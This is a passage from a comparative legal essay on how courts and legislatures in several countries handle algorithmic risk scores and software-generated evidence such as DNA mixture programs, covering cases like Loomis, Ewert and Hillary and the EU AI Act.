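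In February 2026, in the peers' first attempt at reform, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. She withdrew it after the minister offered to look for a way forward, then brought a redrafted amendment in March. By then the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, the detailed rules for running criminal cases. One peer complained, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, that the plan "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron, who also supported the amendment, called the plan a quick fix and asked how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system.

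Ministers had reason to be cautious, because nearly every criminal case now includes phone records, messages or camera footage, and requiring proof that every device worked would slow thousands of trials in which nobody doubts the output. This is a good argument against restoring section 69 word for word, but a weaker one for keeping the same presumption for text messages and complex accounting systems, since Parliament could require proof only for more complex software.

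The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The government's chosen route has a precedent. In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a reliability test for expert evidence much like *Daubert*. The government declined to legislate, and from 2014 court rules and directions gave judges a list of reliability factors instead. Procedural rules can make the prosecution disclose more about a system, and earlier, but by the peers' account of the plan, the court would still start by presuming that the computer is right.

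### What French and Italian courts may not use

French law has limited the use of personality scores in court since 1978. Its data protection law prohibits basing any court decision that involves an assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A judge applying *Daubert* would want to know how accurate a reoffending score was, but the French provision applies regardless of accuracy.

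The same law forbids other official decisions only when they rest *solely* on automated processing. The sentence about courts does not include that word, so a judge cannot comply merely by adding a paragraph of her own reasoning.

The French provision leaves room for argument over what counts as the basis of a decision. A judge may order a report from a psychiatrist, who may consult a scoring tool before writing an opinion in his own words. The judge then relies on a human expert, but the score may have largely shaped the expert's opinion. The provision also doesn't cover evidence software, because a DNA statistic or a speed reading does not evaluate anyone's personality. French judges weigh such results freely, like other evidence.

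Italy instead limits what expert reports can cover. Article 220 of its criminal procedure code does not allow expert reports on the accused's character or personality, tendency to commit crimes, or mental qualities that do not come from illness. The ban does not apply when a court is supervising how a sentence is carried out. An Italian court could therefore consider an expert's view of reoffending risk when deciding on early release, but not when deciding guilt or setting the original sentence.

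The Italian penal code requires the sentencing judge to consider the offender's capacity to commit crimes, based on factors such as motive, criminal record and way of life. The judge must make this prediction but may not get expert help with it. A supporter of risk tools would say that this rule protects the judge's intuition from competing assessments. A good defence of the rule is that it stops a court from trying a defendant for the kind of person he is.

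Article 220 has the same weakness as the American Rule 702 because both were written with human experts in mind. A prosecutor could argue that a printed risk score is a document, not an expert report. If a court agreed, it could admit a program's assessment of character, even though the code does not allow a psychiatrist to give one.

Italy's AI law of September 2025 covers judges' own use of AI. It leaves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing orders. It also requires the Ministry of Justice to promote AI training for judges. The law thus guarantees judges' authority, one of the conditions of meaningful oversight, but they may still have no information about how a program reached its answer.

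### EU duties on the authorities

The European Union regulates the police forces, probation services and companies that build or use the tools. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a data protection law that has applied to criminal justice authorities since 2018, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A member state may authorise such decisions by law, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

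The word "solely" weakens the prohibition, because a judge who signs a detention order after reading a score has made a human decision, at least in form, even if she always follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on the matching rule in general data protection law, but the prohibition still doesn't apply to a court that really weighs a score against other facts.

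The AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble lists characteristics that should never be enough to judge someone without reasonable suspicion, including nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.

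Under the EU AI Act, police may not use an AI system to list likely burglars from age, address and debts alone. The ban probably does not cover a probation officer who scores a convicted burglar and also considers his offence, an interview and his record. The Act classes her tool as high-risk, so it is allowed but has duties attached.

That category includes tools that police, prosecutors or probation services use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, to profile people during an investigation, or to evaluate the reliability of evidence. It also covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A DNA mixture program is hard to classify because it produces evidence, and whether it also evaluates the reliability of evidence is debatable. Many reoffending scores may fall outside the Act because they are regression formulas, and guidelines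 that the European Commission issued in February 2025 exclude some long-established statistical methods, including some uses of logistic regression, from the definition of AI.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly;
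- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to the conditions of meaningful human oversight, but it omits time, unless "support" includes it, and doesn't require anyone to check whether the reviewers ever reject an output. A probation service could comply by training its officers and letting them override the system, even if none of them did so for a year.

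Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority makes a significant, harmful decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A prisoner could learn that a score had counted against his release and roughly how. The article does not entitle him to the code, the training data or the chance to run the tool with different inputs, which his expert would need to find a fault.

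The Act generally lets providers of policing and court systems assess their own compliance, without an outside check before use. Authorities have to register the systems, but policing entries go into a section the public cannot see. *Daubert* hearings are too rare and depend on the defendant's lawyer, but they do let an opponent challenge the developer's evidence.

Most of these duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and moved the date for policing, probation and court systems to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market before that date, providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. A probation service that starts using an AI reoffending score in November 2027 can therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years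 before the oversight duties apply. The ban in Article 5 has no such grace period.

### Where the pattern breaks

American and English rules ask a judge to examine a particular item of evidence, often only if the defence objects. French and EU rules restrict whole classes of tool or place duties on authorities, whether or not a defendant complains. This fits Damaška's account, since officials in a hierarchy are accustomed to general instructions.

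Italy is the clearest exception among civil-law countries. Article 220 is an admissibility rule, and another article of the same code says that a judge may admit a type of evidence the law does not cover only if that evidence is suitable for establishing the facts. Italy adopted a largely adversarial trial in 1989, so these rules may reflect its form of trial more than its civil-law tradition.

American legislatures have sometimes regulated the tool itself. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and documents behind pretrial risk assessments to public inspection and testing, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to resist a defendant's request for them. This gives defendants stronger access rights than the AI Act does. Britain kept a version of the Law Enforcement Directive after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a police decision as solely automated unless a human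 had "meaningful" involvement in it, a standard that is harder to meet with just a signature.

The EU's AI Act spans legal traditions, binding Ireland and Cyprus, whose law has English roots, as well as Germany and France. Ireland, however, has a partial exemption from the ban on crime prediction in police and judicial cooperation. Comparing how courts in Dublin and Berlin treat the same high-risk tool after 2027 will therefore be a better test of tradition's influence than comparing courts in Berlin and Chicago.

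The history of these rules gives some reason to doubt that their wording reflects what courts do. The 2023 change to Rule 702 restated a standard the Supreme Court had set decades earlier, because so many courts were not applying it. Section 69 required proof that a computer worked, but a shop employee's word could be enough. The effect of the French provision is harder to judge. French judges may have avoided scores since 1978 or sometimes relied on them, because a judge can follow a score and leave it out of her reasons.

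## Court rulings on risk scores

Because American rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, defendants in the United States have challenged risk scores by arguing that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles them to a sentence based on accurate information. European defendants and prisoners have relied more on the courts' duty to give reasons and on rights to see their own files.

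### Scores at American sentencing hearings

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended, and mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a 54-item questionnaire on topics such as past convictions, work, family and drug use. Malenchik asked for a new sentence, arguing that the questionnaire was unscientific and discriminatory and that the judge had used the score to punish him more harshly.

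In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may not treat a score as an aggravating circumstance or use it to determine the length of a sentence, but may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. A score can therefore still greatly affect how long someone spends in prison. Suppose two men each receive six years, and the judge suspends four years for the man with the low score but only two for the man with the high score. The first man would spend two years in prison and the second would spend four.

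In Malenchik v. State, the Indiana Supreme Court approved "legitimate" assessment instruments in general. So when Indiana moved to a different set of tools from 2011, judges could use those in the same way, although the court had not examined them.

Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a tool whose formula was secret. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the rating, refused probation and sent him to prison for six years.

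Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated its weights and calculations as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. His expert told the trial court that a judge could not know which population COMPAS had compared him with.

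In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without a dissent. The justices reasoned that he had seen the risk report and could check his answers and criminal record. He could therefore have shown that the report listed an arrest that never happened, but not that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

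- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
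- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a risk score but do not show how accurate it is. A judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin still cannot tell whether 30 or 60 per cent of the people it rates high risk there go on to reoffend. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly objected that the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms of the tool are, and that most judges cannot evaluate it themselves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

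The duty to name independent factors also makes a score's influence hard to detect. The offence and the criminal record can support almost any sentence, so a judge can write the same explanation whether or not the score influenced the decision. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which an appeal court cannot easily check.

When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described a trial court that "considers—but does not base the sentence upon—" a score. The Supreme Court declined the case in June 2017, leaving Loomis's sentence in place. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by the COMPAS vendor equivant, presents the Wisconsin ruling as permission for the state to keep using COMPAS to aid sentencing.

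Another defendant, John Walls, did better with a narrower request. After a Kansas court placed him on probation, he asked for his completed Level of Service questionnaire, but the trial judge gave him only a summary page. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that this had denied him a fair chance to dispute the information behind his probation conditions and ordered a new hearing. Walls won access to the answers and points in his own assessment, but he did not ask for the data needed to tell whether the questionnaire predicts reoffending in Kansas.

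Other challenges fail because defendants raise them too late. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court would not consider a due process objection to a risk tool because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. Defence lawyers therefore have to recognise the problem during a short hearing, often soon after first seeing the score.

### A duty to find out whether the tool works

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, complained for years about five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. He wanted the courts to stop the service from using them on him.

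He relied on the Canadian constitution and on a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government replied that this duty covered only facts, such as a prisoner's record, not test results.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven votes to two that the Correctional Service of Canada had breached its governing statute. The service had long known of concerns that its risk assessment tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without researching whether they did. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. It could not find that the tools discriminated against him because he had not proved that they overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

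The Canadian and Wisconsin courts each considered a tool that nobody had validated for the relevant population. The Wisconsin court required a warning in the defendant's file, while the Canadian court found that the prison service had broken the law by not investigating. Both jurisdictions follow common law, so legal tradition can't explain the difference. The Canadian statute required the prison service to check its information, and Ewert had to show only that it had failed to do so.

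The court gave him only a declaration, and the service could go on using the tools while it studied them. In 2022 Canada's auditor general reported that the service was placing Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security at about twice the rate of others, partly based on a scale not at issue in his case. D'Andrea and Christian (2025) write in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, that AI-based risk tools are not yet in use in Canadian criminal justice but that officials are certain to consider them.

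### Spain's Table of Risk Variables

Spanish prisoners can apply for leave of up to seven days after serving a quarter of their sentence. A board of prison staff makes the first decision, a specialised prison judge reviews it, and a provincial court hears the final appeal. In the largest of Spain's three prison systems, the file includes a percentage from the Table of Risk Variables, a formula that dates from 1993.

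The formula scores ten factors, including foreign nationality, drug dependency, past escapes and earlier leave, and uses logistic regression to convert them into a risk percentage. *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish journalism non-profit Civio, reports that a foreigner from outside the EU without ties to Spain receives the maximum risk even with the lowest score on every other factor. The original study of nearly 1,500 prisoners included only 83 people from that group and only 62 women.

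For most of this time, outsiders knew the factors but not their weights. Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024), in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR*, found the weights in an undated, unregistered report held in a few university libraries. They ran every possible combination of answers through the formula. Of 6,144 combinations, 99.3 per cent produced a rating of high risk or worse, and only nine produced low or very low. Most of these combinations may be rare among real prisoners, so the share of prisoners rated high risk or worse may differ, but the result shows that very little is needed to move a prisoner out of the lower bands.

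The original study's sample may also explain why the percentages are so high. About a third of the sample had gone on leave and returned, and another third had absconded, so about half of those who got leave absconded. In practice, prisoners fail to return from about 0.41 per cent of leaves, a figure cited in *Valoración penitenciaria del riesgo en los permisos de salida* (Chaves Pedrón, 2025), a review of Spanish leave decisions.

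A logistic formula fitted to an evenly split sample gives the average prisoner a risk of about 50 per cent unless its designers correct for this. On these figures, a score of 50 per cent would correspond to a real risk of about 0.4 per cent, and a score of 95 per cent to about 7 per cent. The true risks are probably somewhat higher, because boards grant leave mainly to the prisoners they trust most. Miguel Clemente, the psychologist who led the study, told Civio that the scale should have been centred on 50, but the prison administration treats 40 per cent and above as high risk.

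Civio searched the official database and found 250 provincial court rulings from 2024 that cited the Table. In 206 of them, the court based its decision on the score. It refused leave in 169 because the score was high or worse, and relied on the score to overrule the prison board in 37. Some courts refused leave that the board had recommended even when the score was "normal", because they considered that risk unacceptable too.

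This is good evidence for the prediction that written reasons would at least show when a score was used. Journalists could count these decisions because Spanish courts write down why they refuse leave and publish many of the rulings. They could not have done the same for American bail hearings, where judges often give brief oral reasons.

The courts' reasons were less informative about how much the score contributed. Daniel Amelang, a defence lawyer, told Civio that courts often cite a prisoner's foreign nationality and his high score as separate grounds, even though the score is high because he is foreign.

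The reasons may not reflect the board's thinking either. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who takes part in board meetings without a vote, told Civio that staff often use the Table as a scientific "whitewash" for decisions they have already made. Chaves Pedrón also suspects that boards usually fill it in for the report to the judge. The official instructions encourage this, since a board must give special reasons only if it departs from the Table.

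Courts sometimes override the score. A Madrid court granted leave to a prisoner whom Civio calls Borja, despite his unfavourable score, because he had behaved well and taken part in the prison's activities. He had served eight years of a 34-year sentence. In 2018 an Alicante court granted leave to a man with a normal score of 30 per cent after the board had turned him down for not paying enough of the compensation he owed. Neither court had to examine the formula to decide.

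### Getting hold of the file

Borja's refusal notice listed the letters TVR, the Table's Spanish initials, with a small number beside them and no explanation. Civio found that prisoners normally learn nothing more about their score until they appeal to the provincial court, when their lawyer receives the board's report. By then they have argued their case to the prison judge without the report.

Hassan Ashini, a prisoner in Tenerife, challenged this kind of secrecy. In 2019 he asked for the reports by the prison's educator, psychologist and social worker so that he could contest refusals of leave. The prison and two courts refused, mainly because he could see the reports once a case reached a judge. In *Sentencia 164/2021* (2021), Spain's Tribunal Constitucional called that argument specious. It held that access to official information is a right of its own and that prisoners depend entirely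 on the prison for it. The lower courts had cited security and confidentiality without connecting either to his case.

The court annulled the refusals and sent the case back for a new decision, but it did not order the prison to hand over the reports. The judgment does not mention a risk score, though its reasoning would apply to one. Civio's account suggests that little had changed in practice four years later.

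The Tribunal Constitucional also held, in *Sentencia 119/2019* (2019), that a judge in Lleida had violated a prisoner's rights by denying him legal aid to appeal a refusal of leave. Without a lawyer, he could not argue that the appeal had merit.

### RisCanvi in Catalan courts

Catalonia runs its own prisons and uses a newer tool, RisCanvi. Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025), a guide to AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes 43 risk factors that staff update every six months. RisCanvi uses them to give low, medium or high ratings for five kinds of behaviour, including violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence and reoffending.

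For *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, Alemán Aróstegui (2023) interviewed prison staff, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers about how they use RisCanvi ratings. One prison lawyer admitted that some reports to the court give only "RisCanvi: M-M-A-B-A", the Spanish initials for medium, medium, high, low, high. A psychologist said that staff do not know how the algorithm weights the factors, so they cannot explain or dispute a result.

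The three judges she interviewed said nobody had given them any information about RisCanvi and they had looked it up themselves. All three said they weigh the rating alongside the rest of the report and can approve leave for a high-risk prisoner if there is a plan to manage the risk. One said a refusal based on RisCanvi alone would lack proper reasons. But another admitted that in such cases judges work somewhat blindly, and that a high rating is hard to overlook.

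Staff can correct a rating they disagree with, though how often they do so is disputed. This power can hurt the prisoner, because if staff recommend leave without correcting a high rating, judges and prosecutors may infer that they doubt their own recommendation. Prosecutors, who usually oppose leave when ratings are high, told Alemán Aróstegui that a written explanation does not make up for an uncorrected rating.

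One defence lawyer sometimes asked the court to make staff specify how they reached a RisCanvi result. The courts refused every time, saying the report already contained all the information. Loomis had more access, since he at least saw the answers that went into his score. One judge said he planned to start asking for the underlying evidence, because he thought courts should treat a RisCanvi result like any expert opinion and have an expert interpret it.

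Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, goes further and argues that prison judges defer to RisCanvi almost completely. He bases this on audits, laws and other scholars' work, including Alemán Aróstegui's, but not on a sample of rulings. Her interviews support the weaker claim that judges hesitate to go against a high rating they cannot examine. Judges' accounts of their own independence are not strong evidence either, and a study of Catalan rulings like Civio's would provide better evidence than both.

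### German and Dutch reasons

German courts deal with risk scores most directly in preventive detention, which keeps an offender in custody after the sentence because he remains dangerous. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the judge must make the prediction of dangerousness and may not leave it to an expert. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that statistical instruments can indicate a basic level of risk but held that they cannot replace an expert's detailed assessment of the individual. A judgment that merely repeats a score can therefore be reversed.

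Loomis made nearly the same argument about group data, but the Wisconsin court only required a sentence on it in a warning notice. In Germany, the principle determines what the expert has to do and what the court has to write. However, an individual assessment is not necessarily a better one. Psychologists have compared formulas with clinical judgment since the 1950s and found that formulas usually predict at least as well. Researchers can measure a score's error rate, which they usually cannot do for a psychiatrist's impression of one defendant. The German rule protects defendants from crude scores but can replace them with opinions that are harder to check.

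Dutch judgments usually summarise the probation service's report in a passage on the defendant's circumstances. The passage often gives the service's rating of the risk of reoffending (low, average or high) and the conditions it recommends. Probation officers used both OxRec and their own judgment to reach that rating. A reader who sees only "average" cannot tell whether the officer changed the tool's rating or what percentage risk OxRec calculated.

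Under Dutch law, a court that rejects a defence lawyer's explicit, well-supported position must explain why. But a risk category without the calculation behind it gives a lawyer little to support a position with. An inspectorate, rather than a defence lawyer, exposed the faults in OxRec. It is also harder for outsiders to see that a tool was involved in the Dutch rulings than in the Spanish ones.

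### When the score is the decision

The EU limits solely automated decisions, and its Court of Justice ruled in a credit case on whether a score counts as a decision when a person acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, whom the court calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a general description of the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

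In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen, so nobody would be responsible.

The *SCHUFA* test concerns what the recipient does with the score in practice. Wisconsin's court instead looked mainly at what the judge said, and accepted an assurance that the score had not determined the sentence. If the *SCHUFA* approach applied to prison leave, Civio's 206 rulings would be relevant evidence. But *SCHUFA* concerned general data protection law, not the Law Enforcement Directive. A Spanish prison score also starts with staff filling in a form and then goes to a board and a judge, so a government could plausibly argue that the process is not solely automated.

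A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with trade secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. A similar rule for criminal cases would at least put a risk score's formula before a judge, whereas in *Loomis* neither the defendant nor any judge saw it.

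Spain's Supreme Court went further that year in a case about government software that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the court ordered the government to give the source code to Civio, which had sued for access. The court held that the government could not refuse by default on grounds of intellectual property or national security. Civio still had not received the code by the end of 2025.

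### What defendants could check

To check a score fully, a defendant needs the answers that went into it, the formula, and records of how often people with the same score reoffended. No defendant or prisoner in these cases obtained all three from a court. Loomis and Walls could check the answers. Ewert showed that nobody had done the research for people like him, but he did not get a corrected score.

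Spanish prisoners can now recalculate their results because researchers published the formula after a library search and Civio built a public simulator as part of a journalism project. In June 2025, Chaves Pedrón still described the algorithm's makeup as secret. The outcome records remain unavailable. When Civio asked the interior ministry how scores related to decisions on leave, the ministry replied that it could not extract statistics from the Table.

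The prediction that adversarial testing works when the defence has access and money remains largely untested for risk scores, because no defence expert in these cases had the full tool. The results do not favour court-run systems either, since German and Spanish judges could demand an explanation but the Catalan courts refused the one lawyer who asked for it. Statutes and public ownership of the tool made more difference than the type of trial. The reasons civil-law courts gave for their decisions did show how often they relied on a score, but this helped researchers more than it helped the prisoners concerned.

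### Cases missing from the law reports

Published rulings are a poor sample of the decisions in which scores matter. Malenchik and Loomis both pleaded guilty and still appealed their sentences, but many American plea agreements include a promise not to appeal. A defendant may also accept a deal because his lawyer expects a high score to count against him, and then no judge rules on the score. Bail hearings may last minutes, and a challenge to one often becomes moot because the case ends before an appeal court can hear it.

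The 250 Spanish rulings cover only prisoners who appealed, and Civio could count only published decisions that named the Table. The rulings therefore cannot show how often the Table influences decisions on prison leave overall. Dutch courts publish only a small share of their judgments, and judges who sit alone on minor cases usually announce theirs orally.

Appeals also reveal scores that are too high much more readily than scores that are too low, because prisoners have no reason to challenge an error in their favor. Prosecutors could object, but they would need some sign that the score was wrong, and a low score gives them little reason to look for one.

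## Court rulings on evidence produced by software

Software that produces evidence is used before the verdict, when the rules of evidence apply, so defendants have more ways to challenge it than to challenge a risk score. American defendants have mostly asked the judge to exclude the result or asked for the program's source code. European defendants have mostly asked for the data behind the result or for the chance to search the same material as the prosecution.

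### Asking the judge to exclude the result

In 2010 somebody strangled a man with a guitar amplifier cord in his New York State apartment. The state police laboratory found mixed DNA on the cord and on the victim's shirt. Its analysts ignored signal peaks below a set height, because faint signals are hard to interpret. For the back of the collar, they calculated that about 1 in 1,088 unrelated people would fit the mixture. They considered the mixture on the cord too complex to compare with the DNA of the suspect, John Wakefield.

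Prosecutors then sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program, TrueAllele, also uses the faint peaks. The program tries a very large number of possible DNA profiles for the contributors, calculates how well each combination would explain the peaks, and uses the results to assign a probability to every profile. It compares the profiles with the suspect's only after this step. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the same piece of collar and 5.88 billion for the cord.

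Wakefield's lawyers asked the judge to exclude these figures under the *Frye* test of general acceptance. The prosecution called Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and designed TrueAllele, and two scientists from the state laboratory. They described about 25 validation studies, including four that laboratories had run independently of the company. The defence called no witness at the hearing but had an affidavit from Ranajit Chakraborty, a DNA expert who had sat on the state panel that approved TrueAllele. He doubted that anyone had tested the program enough on samples like these.

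The New York Court of Appeals, in *People v Wakefield* (2022), agreed that the jury could hear the software's results. Judge Jenny Rivera thought this was a mistake, because the developer had taken part in most of the studies and no independent expert had seen the code, which the company kept as a trade secret. She still voted to uphold the conviction because she found the other evidence overwhelming. Wakefield had told three people that he choked the victim. The defence's biologist agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, but suggested that it might have got there indirectly.

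Federal judges ask more questions under *Daubert* but have mostly reached the same answer. In Michigan, police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix, a program created by a scientist at a New Zealand government institute, attributed 7 per cent of the DNA on the gun, or eight or nine cells' worth, to one contributor. It calculated that the DNA results were 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was that contributor than if he was not. Both sides hired experts. The judge then appointed two of her own, using a power that Gless and colleagues want American judges to use more often. Her two experts disagreed about whether STRmix was reliable in this case, and she excluded the result.

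In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit reversed a district judge's decision to exclude evidence from STRmix, a DNA analysis program. One of the two court-appointed experts was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert, and had worked on the case for the defence. The appeal judges therefore counted only the other expert, who had found STRmix reliable, as independent. A judge who wants a neutral expert on DNA software may have few people to choose from.

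The appeal judges also relied on a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 per cent of them, and most of the remaining 2,700 or so received low ratios. Like most validation studies, this one shows that the program seldom produces strong evidence against the wrong person, but it does not show whether 49 million was the right figure.

The Sixth Circuit left doubts about the laboratory's testing to the jury. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to curb that practice, but it has not made DNA programs much easier to exclude. In March 2026, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, the Third Circuit required the government to meet the amended rule's standard of proof and still approved TrueAllele. The program had reported a ratio of 11.5 trillion linking Anderson to a gun in a bag that also held his identity card. Prosecutors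 cited 42 validation studies, of which eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin co-wrote seven of those eight.

Anderson's experts argued that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele. The court replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. The choice of field can decide the outcome, because people who use a program in their daily work are likely to accept it.

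The same choice can lead a court to reject a defendant's own evidence. In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-homicide case in Washington State, the defence hired an expert to sharpen a bystander's blurry phone video of about 10 seconds of the shooting. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington court rejects novel use of AI enhanced video in trial*, the expert used an AI editing tool to increase the resolution and smooth the edges of objects. Prosecutors objected under *Frye*.

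In March 2024 a US judge excluded a video enhanced by AI. Film-makers used the enhancement tool widely, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the judge held the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the AI model, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). The ruling makes sense, because a program that adds detail to a blurry image can add detail that was never there. But the same objection is harder to raise against police software that has years of published studies, and few defendants could pay for such studies of a tool that helps them.

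### Two DNA programs and one fingernail sample

In October 2011 somebody strangled Garrett Phillips, a 12-year-old boy, in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. The state laboratory excluded him from every sample it could compare with his DNA. It could neither include nor exclude him from a scraping from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, because the scraping held too little information.

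Cybergenetics ran the data through TrueAllele in 2013. Perlin (2016) reports in *Fighting for DNA Justice* that the program found no statistical connection to Hillary, either then or after the laboratory supplied better data in 2014. The judge later called the TrueAllele results inconclusive.

Prosecutors then turned to STRmix. Its co-developer, John Buckleton, reported a ratio of 526,000 and a more cautious figure of 335,000, according to the developer's own account, *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*.

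Suppose that all the other evidence put the odds of Hillary's guilt at 1 to 100 and, for the moment, that only the killer could have left DNA under the boy's nails. STRmix's figure would then raise the odds to 526,000 × 1/100, or 5,260 to 1, a probability of guilt above 99.9 per cent. An inconclusive result, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1, would leave the odds at 1 to 100 and the probability at about 1 per cent.

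Much of the gap came from choices people made before the program ran. STRmix ignores peaks below a threshold, which the New York laboratory set at 50 fluorescence units. Perlin's slides include STRmix runs that use other thresholds but otherwise keep the New Zealand laboratory's choices. The last column uses the same starting odds of 1 to 100.

| Smallest peak counted (units) | STRmix ratio | Probability of guilt |
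|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 23% |
| 60 | 250 | 71% |
| 50 | 15,500,000 | over 99.99% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

A high threshold discards faint peaks that match Hillary, while a low one includes faint peaks that Perlin (2016) argued, in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, did not come from him. Other settings also affected the ratio. At 50 units, it fell from 15.5 million to 69,200 when the analyst kept all the "stutter" peaks, which are false signals that arise when a laboratory copies DNA.

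Perlin sells the rival program, so his choice of runs deserves some suspicion. STRmix's developers reply that 50 was the threshold the laboratory had validated. At that level, eleven DNA variants matched Hillary and none was left unexplained. Buckleton told the court that a run at 30 would have required reprocessing the original signal, and that he was curious about the result.

The assumption that only the killer could have left the DNA is also too strong, since Hillary had lived with the boy. Suppose that a guilty Hillary would have left DNA under the nails half the time and an innocent one, through ordinary contact, 1 time in 100. Even if the DNA were certainly his, it would then multiply the odds of guilt by only 0.5/0.01, or 50, raising them from 1:100 to 1:2, a probability of about 33 per cent. A bigger number from either program could not raise that probability further. The Sixth Circuit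 recognized the same problem in Gissantaner's case, where a handshake with his roommate might have carried his cells to the gun.

In *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (2016), Judge Felix Catena of the St. Lawrence County Court excluded the STRmix result because the state laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples. He accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, and he did not have to decide which program was right. Buckleton had borrowed settings from other laboratories and had set the rate at which stray DNA contaminates a sample at zero, when a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Hillary chose a trial without a jury, so Catena, like a German judge, had to disregard a figure he had already seen. He acquitted Hillary in September 2016.

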